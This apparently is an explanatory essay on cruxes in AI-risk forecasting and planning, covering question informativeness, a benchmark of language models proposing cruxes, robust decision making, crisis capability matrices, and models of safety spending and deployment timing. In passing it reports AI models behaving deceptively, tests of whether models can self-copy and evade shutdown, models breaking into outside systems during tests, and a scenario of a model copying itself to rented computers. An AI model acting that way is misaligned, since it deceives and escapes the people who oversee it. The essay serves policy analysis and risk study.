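The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative ($p = .025$). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

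The comparison favours the new questions because people on forecasting sites don't choose questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction, and because most of the new questions had already passed a first round of scoring, largely by the same eight people. A fairer test would compare the best of 75 expert questions with the best of 75 popular ones.

The second-highest score also depended heavily on one forecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without it, the average for the new 2030 questions falls from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still far above the popular questions' 0.1%. The study reports means, whereas the adversarial collaboration's table uses medians, so a question that scored 3.6% here was not necessarily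 more useful to the typical forecaster than one that scored 2.4% there.

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each. Their top question was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 14.7% of the maximum, compared with 0.4% among the superforecasters. For the experts, the 2030 questions averaged 0.6%, and those that resolve later averaged 5.9%. The questions that these experts found most useful will therefore resolve too late to inform a grant decision this year.

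It is also hard to guess what would change someone else's mind. Before the experts answered, colleagues who knew their views well tried to pick the questions the experts would find most informative. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. A question that staff had drawn at random from the bottom half came second in the experts' ranking.

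### Can language models find cruxes?

Interviewing experts and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, so it would help if a language model could do it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should resolve within a particular 30-day period. Another AI system then determined whether and when the crux had resolved. The score depended on how the market price moved from the 24 hours before the crux resolved to the 24 hours after.

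A market shows only what happened. If police arrest a suspect, nobody sees what the price would have been otherwise or knows the true probability of the arrest, and the entropy formula requires both. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by using the KL divergence of the price change that did occur as the score. Because a yes happens with probability $q$ and a no with probability $1-q$, these scores average out to the value of information over many questions, as long as prices are good estimates of probability and the crux caused the change.

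The earlier example shows why the method doesn't use the fall in entropy as its score. After a yes, the forecaster moves from 20% to 40% and becomes less certain, so entropy rises by 0.25 bits. After a no, it falls by 0.21 bits. The average is a fall of 0.07 bits, which matches the average KL score, but scoring a single result by entropy would make a highly informative answer look harmful. The KL scores, 0.15 for a yes and 0.04 for a no, are never negative and vary less when price changes are small. Both measures can be used to score a language model across many cruxes, but neither can show how informative any one crux was.

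Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.016 bits, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, with 0.009. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, nearly half the best score, because prices move all the time. Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and that result isn't corrected for testing eight models. Picking the largest price change with hindsight would have scored 0.129, but no model could be expected to foresee every surprise.

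The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a general index of AI capability, which suggests that newer models should do better. But the correlation is based on eight models, and the researchers left out the latest ones because their training data might have revealed how the questions turned out. In a separate test, other AI forecasters' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when they were given the outcomes of Opus 4.6's cruxes.

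Small differences in wording had large effects on a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, two models proposed cruxes about whether the police would catch someone. The crux that required only an arrest scored 0.135 bits, while the one that also required charges scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted to the arrest.

The same method would be hard to use for existential risk from AI. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct, so its price wouldn't be a good measure of what people believe. A planner would have to rely on people's own conditional forecasts or find a market on some less drastic outcome.

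### The 2030 cruxes so far

In mathematics, at least, AI has advanced faster than either side expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. In the adversarial collaboration, on a question about whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI systems have since solved famous open problems.

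By the participants' own account, this should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median would be 20% after a yes and 24% after a no, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. However, nobody asked how they would react to many surprises at once. Several capabilities arriving years early might be stronger evidence than any one alone.

Another question from the conditional trees study, about deceptive AI, has probably been answered yes. A leading developer could trigger a yes by publicly reporting that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively, and developers have since published such reports. The superforecasters had given a yes a 32% chance and the experts 66%. On average, the superforecasters said a yes would roughly triple their estimate of the chance of extinction, while the experts expected to raise theirs by only about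 a tenth.

The evaluators' question from the adversarial collaboration has a stricter condition. The answer is yes only if evaluators conclude that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Models have broken into outside computer systems during tests, which is relevant evidence but not enough on its own.

Little is known yet about whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. The best evidence so far comes from seven of their superforecasters, who gave new estimates in early 2024. Two had roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five hadn't changed theirs. The increases may have come from events in between or from the exercise itself, in which the forecasters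 thought through 16 combinations of warning signs. These new estimates can't show whether anyone changed their mind in the way an earlier conditional forecast predicted.

The institute now also runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which could track such changes by questioning the same people repeatedly. After a critic complained, the institute corrected how its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* described a 23% forecast for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The 23% is the share of the panel that the average expert thinks will choose "rapid" as the closest match, not the probability that experts give the scenario. An expert who is sure that progress won't be rapid could still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

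### A high score marks a belief crux

All these scores measure changes in belief, and none of their formulas includes an action, so a high score marks a belief crux. The foundation described earlier would make the same grant whether the risk was 10% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, learning which is right removes about 2.4% of the entropy on average, as much as the concerned group's best question did, but it wouldn't change the foundation's decision.

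A question can also score low even though its answer could change the decision. Suppose the foundation gives alignment research a 30% chance of being tractable and so plans to fund the policy group, which removes 1.5 percentage points of risk whether or not research is tractable. If the foundation keeps to that plan, learning whether research is tractable wouldn't change its estimate of the risk, so the question scores zero. But learning that research is tractable would lead it to fund research instead, so getting the answer would reduce risk by an average of 0.45 percentage points. Even if the forecasters allow for this change of plan, the question scores only about 0.1% of the maximum.

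Conditional forecasts, like the arrows on MTAIR's map, can mislead a funder about what an action would do. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants considered everything they could infer from a yes, not just the effect of the event. A strict AI law might lower the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that something alarming has happened. A forecaster could therefore expect to be more worried after the law passes and still think that the law helps. A funder who took that forecast as advice would oppose a law that the forecaster supports.

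To find decision cruxes, forecasters would also have to estimate how each answer would change the effect of an action. McCaslin and colleagues plan to do part of this with "risk mitigation forecasts", in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost. A funder could then look for questions whose answers would change the ranking of those policies, even if the answers hardly changed anyone's probability of catastrophe.

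## Planning when nobody trusts the probabilities

After eight weeks of argument, the two groups in the adversarial collaboration still put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. A funder who has to act this year can't wait for them to agree. Some planners therefore look for robust actions, which do reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of trying to find the right probabilities. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are.

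Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite British pandemic planning as a warning in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The UK was right to worry about a pandemic, and influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

### Scenario planning

Convergence Analysis recommends using scenario planning alongside forecasting, which it thinks has a poor record on AI. A planner chooses a few strategic parameters, gives each a few possible values, treats every combination as a scenario, and asks how well each strategy would do in each scenario.

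Its example combines two existing sets of possibilities into a grid of nine scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek considered three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for AI safety, which it called optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic.

Anthropic tested its own research against the second set. That research includes developing techniques to make AI safer and measuring how safe AI is. In the pessimistic case the techniques fail, but the measurements can still help convince everyone else that the problem is insoluble. Measurement is therefore useful at all three levels of difficulty, while the value of new safety techniques depends on the actual level.

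The grid also shows why a planner shouldn't judge parameters one at a time. Most people worried about AI would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five. But if alignment is easy, they might prefer it sooner, because they would get the benefits sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had only five parameters but 486 combinations, so they mostly considered each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. That made the problem manageable, but the quality of the scenarios depends on the experts' forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to rely on less. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through every combination by hand at around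 four to six parameters.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses scenario planning to compare three strategies, with alignment difficulty and timelines as the two main parameters. No strategy was best in every scenario, so a government still has to consider which scenarios are more likely. Convergence Analysis accepts this and suggests using scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

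### Regret, and the conditions that make a plan fail

Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, replaces the handful of scenarios with hundreds or thousands of computer simulations. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards, starting with a plan and searching for the conditions under which it fails. Analysts normally predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. People may then argue about the prediction instead of the plan, or accept the prediction and risk being badly surprised.

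A common measure of failure is regret, the difference between what an action achieves in a scenario and what the best available action would have achieved there. If $V(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ in scenario $s$, then

$$\text{regret}(a,s)=\max_{a'}V(a',s)-V(a,s)$$

The table applies this to three grants, using invented numbers. Each entry is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, with the regret in brackets.

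| Grant | AI comes late | AI comes soon, alignment is manageable | AI comes soon, alignment is very hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train new alignment researchers | 6 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Prepare a treaty on large training runs | 1 (5) | 0 (2) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Protect AI models from theft | 3 (3) | 2 (0) | 2 (3) | 3 |

One rule, minimax regret, chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is protection against theft. Another rule sets a limit on acceptable regret and counts the scenarios in which each action stays within it. With a limit of 3 points, protection against theft passes in all three scenarios, and each of the other grants passes in two. With a limit of 2, protection against theft passes in only one, while the others still pass in two. The limit can therefore be a crux. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of these rules, Mogensen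 and Thorstad (2022) found no guidance in RAND's work on how small a "small" regret should be.

One reason to count the futures in which an action is good enough, instead of those in which it is best, is that it stops two nearly identical plans from splitting the count between them. The same problem occurs in elections. Suppose 60% of voters favour a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology and 40% favour the tax alone. If someone proposes a second version of the combination and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. This is much less likely to happen if people can vote for every option they find acceptable.

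Suppose the funder prefers to train researchers. If AI comes soon but alignment is manageable, the regret is only 1 point. The plan goes badly wrong only if AI comes soon and alignment is very hard. That combination is the crux, so a funder who asked only about timelines would leave out the difficulty of alignment.

RAND found a crux of this kind in a California water agency's 2005 plan, which aimed to meet growing demand with more groundwater and recycled water but didn't consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three conditions together accounted for most of these high-cost futures: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. The plan should have done reasonably well unless all three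 occurred.

The method can also show that a conclusion depends on an assumption nobody meant to rely on. In 2007, before renewing a federal programme that shared insurers' losses from terrorism, Congress wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that it would, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two that mattered most were this compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. With almost any other assumption about compensation, the two agencies would have found that the programme saved money.

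The planner can introduce probabilities at the end of the analysis, after learning which ones matter. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another. In the table, if the two scenarios in which AI comes soon are equally likely, training researchers has the highest expected value when the probability that AI comes late is above one third. Protection against theft is best when that probability is between one fifth and one third, and the treaty is best when it is below one fifth.

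By the same calculation, if AI is 50% likely to come late, training researchers removes 3.25 points on average and protection against theft removes 2.5. A funder who chooses protection against theft because its maximum regret is smaller gives up 0.75 points on average to avoid being badly wrong.

### Plans that change when conditions change

RAND also tested a version of the water agency's 25-year plan in which the agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and took further action if the gap grew too large. Even with the same first steps as the original plan, this cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to add some early investment in recycling and storage, which lowered the number to 25.

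An adaptive plan needs signposts, events that planners agree in advance will make them change course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that governments planning around long timelines revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The funder in the table could start by training researchers and agree to switch to the treaty if it sees signs that AI is coming soon and that alignment is very hard.

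This works only if the signs appear early enough. A treaty can take years to negotiate. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal for a new think tank, consultancy or software project, also warns that developers and governments may keep the most important signs secret until it is time to react. In that case, planners have to make some preparations before they know whether they will need them.

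According to the proposal, nobody was known to be using these computer methods for AI governance. One obstacle is that nobody has modeled how a treaty affects the chance of an AI takeover as well as the water agency modeled rivers, aquifers and demand. Running a bad model ten thousand times repeats its mistakes in every run. If several think tanks adapted one shared model, they might also all make the same mistakes, whereas now their separate mistakes partly offset one another.

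In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) nevertheless propose a robust strategy for the United States without such a model. They advise against prioritizing either winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down. They recommend that the country aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. If we run this analysis backwards too, the strategy looks weakest when alignment is very hard, because avoiding disaster may then require slowing AI down.

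### Preparing a government for an AI crisis

Mengesha had argued in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) that AI governance concentrates on preventing disasters and neglects what people would do during one. In the August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in each disaster, which they think is easier to answer than how likely each one is. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut those computers down.

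The study covers four classes of scenario: people lose control of an AI, someone uses AI to concentrate power, AI contributes to a biological disaster, or AI contributes to a cyber disaster. For each class the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. The resulting library has 28 or 29 scenarios. (The study gives both numbers.)

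The team then built a matrix of these scenarios and 65 government capabilities. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off the deployment of an AI system. For each combination of scenario and capability, raters first decide whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 3.

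The team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before its officials agree about the probabilities or how much risk to accept. The team recommends choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which costs little.

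The exception was a rule that counts a capability only where it would change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployment in 32%, the highest share. So the main crux in choosing between the two is whether the government wants a capability that helps a little in most crises or one that is decisive in fewer. Mobilising institutions is also likely to score well on breadth because almost any crisis calls for it.

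Loss of control looked especially hard to prepare for. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government missing even one of those 12 might fail. Governments could also improvise less of what they needed than in the biological and cyber scenarios.

All of these rankings depend on which scenarios are in the library. The team weights the scenarios equally to avoid relying on predictions, but admits that the library's contents then act as hidden weights. In an American planning exercise in the 2000s, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

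The AI library leans towards fast and severe crises. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the more severe ones. The UK government has published five descriptions of what AI might be like in 2030, and only about 14% of the library's scenarios fit the one called "Slow Burn". The rankings are therefore less reliable for someone who expects slow progress. The team argues that choosing the features in advance makes the bias visible, and that another team can choose different ones and see what changes.

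### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes a less formal approach to the same problem. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he distinguishes a plan, which assumes people will fail unless they achieve several things, from a playbook, a set of moves that each improve the odds. He prefers a playbook because he thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it achieve little more. The table summarises his four moves and adds a condition that could make each one fail, mostly drawn from the objections he discusses.

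| Move | What some success would do | What great success would do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Help align the first AIs with roughly human abilities | Provide a cheap method that works on far more capable AI | AI outgrows its supervisors too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Make leading companies more careful | Lead to rules that governments enforce internationally | Careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them |
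| A careful AI company | Fund safety work and set an example | Use a lead of several months for safety research by AI | Its leaders prove less careful than they seemed |
| Information security | Make AI models harder to steal | Possibly contain even a misaligned AI, which he calls far-fetched | Determined governments steal the models anyway |

Whether people need a plan or a playbook affects what they should do next. Suppose a plan needs three steps to succeed, with chances of 90%, 90% and 20%. Raising the weakest by 10 percentage points adds 8.1 points to the chance of success, while doing the same for either of the others adds 1.8, so anyone who can should work on the weakest step. In a playbook, each move helps whatever happens to the rest, so people can reasonably choose the one they are best at, which is Karnofsky's advice to most of them. The crux is how likely humanity is to survive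 by default, and Karnofsky acknowledges that people who think it has almost no chance will want something more like a plan.

In its checklist for AI safety proposals, BlueDot Impact asks for a plan whose actions would be enough to leave the world in a good state if people carried them all out. A good plan should also survive the failure of some of its parts. Karnofsky designed his playbook to survive such failures, but he doesn't promise that its actions would be enough.

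The weakness of a playbook is that a move may not help at all. Karnofsky calls the careful AI company the move with the most potential for harm, because a company founded to make the AI race safer could speed it up. He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A funder can't treat this move as robust without judging the company's leaders and how much it would accelerate everyone else.

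Efforts to set standards have had mixed results. Karnofsky hoped companies would adopt voluntary rules that governments would later copy. Leading developers adopted if-then policies, and California and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI. But Mengesha and colleagues report that the companies' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has been to slow down only if rivals take measures the company can verify.

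### Do the probabilities come back?

A planner who counts scenarios may be implicitly assigning probabilities. With a regret limit of 2 points, training researchers and preparing a treaty each pass in two of the table's three scenarios. If the planner splits "AI comes late" into two scenarios, one in the 2040s and one in the 2060s, with the same numbers in both, training researchers passes in three of four scenarios and the treaty in two. Splitting the table's last scenario instead puts the treaty ahead, so the ranking can change without anyone learning anything about AI.

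Mogensen and Thorstad point to an early paper on robustness that ranks decisions by how many acceptable outcomes each leaves open. The paper openly states that this gives the same ranking as treating all outcomes as equally likely and caring only about whether each is acceptable.

Planners can try to avoid this by looking for a plan that does well on most of the probability estimates the evidence allows, instead of in most scenarios. But judging what counts as "most" also requires weighting the estimates. If a planner treats those weights as probabilities, the estimates again average out to a single probability of catastrophe.

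Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct and the planner doesn't know which. If the evidence is too weak to support any precise estimate, none of them is correct, and the weights measure something else. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because supporters of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't help someone who counts scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

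Splitting a scenario has no effect on minimax regret, because the rule doesn't count scenarios. But leaving one out can change the result. If the planner omits the scenario in which AI comes soon and alignment is very hard, the largest regret from training researchers falls from 5 points to 1, and that grant becomes the best choice. In a discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods conceded that the worry about arbitrary scenarios was justified. The supporter said that planning for wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, and pointed to methods for choosing scenarios more carefully. But excluding a scenario as too unrealistic still involves a rough judgement of its probability.

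A better defence is that rough judgements are often enough. A RAND study compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. It mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of markets departing from textbook assumptions about how new technologies spread. The combination was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or high. Officials could disagree about both probabilities and still choose the same policy, as long as their estimates fell on the same side of the boundary where the better policy changed.

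## Models that calculate how much to spend and when to proceed

A government choosing between two policies may only need to know which side of a boundary its estimates fall on, but it needs a number to set a budget for AI safety or a date for launching a powerful AI system. A few economists and philosophers have built models that produce such numbers. Nearly every input to these models changes the answer a little. The cruxes are the values at which the best action changes in kind, from spending nothing to spending something, or from waiting to going ahead.

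### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

US government agencies value each life that a safety policy saves at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies this calculation to AI and draws a comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount.

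The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the *whole* risk. If the money would remove only a tenth of it, they should pay at most $10,000. Jones describes how well spending works with two numbers. The first, $\phi$, is the share of the risk that any amount of money could remove. The second, $\xi$, is the share of that removable part that a full year's GDP would remove. If a country spends a share $s$ of its GDP every year for $T$ years, the remaining risk is

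$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[1-\phi+\phi(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if it spends nothing. Jones's main case has a 1% risk, a period of ten years, and one half for both $\phi$ and $\xi$. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. It falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

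### Checking the budget

The main result is hard to reconcile with the calculation Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person using his figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The explanation appears to be a slip in the units. The model counts spending in ten-year periods, so one unit is ten years of income. A typical American's remaining life is worth about 180 *years* of consumption, or 18 of these periods, but Jones enters 180. The table shows what happens to the best budget, as a share of GDP each year, if he enters 18 and leaves everything else alone. (The two larger risks in the middle column extend his calculation.)

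| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's model | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. A very large budget could still be right, because Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But the level of risk is now a decision crux, since spending is not worthwhile at his benchmark of 1%. The abstract of the book-chapter version keeps the claim about 1% of GDP.

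Today's AI safety funding could still be worthwhile where the third column shows a budget of zero, because Jones's curve includes no unusually good projects at the start. In his main case, the curve implies that the first $1 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.000012 percentage points. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, that spending would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.00003 points. A funder who thinks the best early projects are at least three times as effective as the curve implies should therefore pay for them.

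Nobody has measured how effective efforts to reduce AI risk are, and the total worth spending on them is even harder to estimate. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's results to estimate that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. (Three "OOMs", or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.) That estimate assumes spending would remain effective at a scale nobody has tried. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

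Philanthropists also have to decide when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* calculates a spending schedule and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. A donor who earns 5% a year has $1.63 after ten years for every dollar saved. If a dollar would do as much good then as now, saving is better only if there is more than a 61% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then.

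### Why wait, and why not

The same trade-off between acting now and later applies to AI. Delaying a system gives researchers more time to make it safe, but postpones its benefits and leaves people exposed to other risks in the meantime.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers only the effect of timelines on total existential risk. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risks, which come from a single event. Nuclear war is a state risk, and creating a superintelligence is a step risk. An aligned superintelligence could then protect humanity from most other dangers.

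McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less. If these were the only other danger, humanity could wait centuries to build superintelligence without adding much risk.

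The stronger argument for hurrying is that an aligned superintelligence, if it comes first, might help people handle other dangerous new technologies, such as engineered viruses. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the combined risk from these technologies at about 8% this century. That is only about 0.08 percentage points a year, so on these figures delay remains the safer choice.

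McAleese also suggests a shortcut of favouring delay if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined. This can give the wrong answer because whether delay helps depends on how fast the risks change. If the risk from AI is 50% and no amount of research will lower it, waiting only adds exposure to the other risks.

His preferred solution resembles defensive acceleration, which would make waiting less risky by reducing the other dangers. He warns that a long delay could also make computer hardware so cheap that many careless groups could build a superintelligence.

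### The stopping rule

Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe if a developer goes ahead today. Another year of research removes a fraction $r$ of it, a gain of $rp$. But during that year there is a probability $h$ of losing whatever the decision-maker hopes AI will protect. That loss matters only in the cases where AI would have gone well, so it costs $h(1-p)$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

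$$rp>h(1-p)$$

and the time to go ahead is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{h}{h+r}$$

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, and other causes have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the best time to deploy AGI is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

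Binder also points out that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk, so sharing safety techniques might not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 15% might persuade a selfish developer to launch at once, while a more careful one would keep working until the risk was below 1%.

### The best date for people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to the lives of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

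His first model has only two options, to launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now therefore increases life expectancy if

$$(1-p)\times1400>40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the model leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). The stopping point is

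$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

This rule is almost the same as the earlier one, with the death rate in place of $h$. The threshold is slightly lower because people also live through the years they spend waiting. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait nine years.

An earlier model by Jones, which weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction, also left out some options. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) added pauses and economic growth that doesn't depend on AI to the model, and found that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In new code that Houlden posted later, pausing was better than not pausing in some cases.

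Bostrom then changed the model's assumptions about how much people value different parts of their lives. The table shows the best delay if the risk starts at 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Research cuts risk 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
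| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The discount rate hardly matters if research is fast, but if research is slow, it can change the best choice from launching now to waiting almost thirty years. Discounting makes centuries of extra life worth much less, so people have more reason to protect the decades they already expect.

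### A short pause at the end

Bostrom summarises his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then perhaps pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their research.

The length of the best pause depends heavily on how long he assumes this burst of safety progress will last. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly for the five years after that. He gives the best pause for 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk. In 44 of them some pause is best, and 32 of those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. The results support pausing while safety research is unusually productive,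 but a developer can't learn from them how long that will be.

Bostrom also models an adaptive plan that uses safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one scenario, developers who can't test should wait 1.5 years and accept a 15.1% risk. With tests, they wait three years on average, and the average risk at launch is 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that pass can launch sooner.

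### Whose future counts?

The stopping rule makes it easy to compare people with different values who agree about the technology. In this table, research cuts the risk by 10% a year from a starting point of 50%. The rows about people use Bostrom's formula, and the last row uses Binder's example.

| What the decision-maker wants to protect | Go ahead when the risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The life of someone with 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
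| The life of someone with 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| The life of someone with 60 years left | 13% | 13 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.9% | 38 years |

Even people who care only about themselves should prefer different launch dates. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably make the best launch date earlier.

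A little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

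Whether to count future people can also be a crux for Jones's budget. He tries counting future generations equal in size to the present population and values each future life at twice what an average living person has left. In his model, this raises the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With consistent units, the best budget rises from nothing to about 2.7%, so a government that accepted every other number in his main case would have to decide whether to count future people before deciding whether to spend anything.

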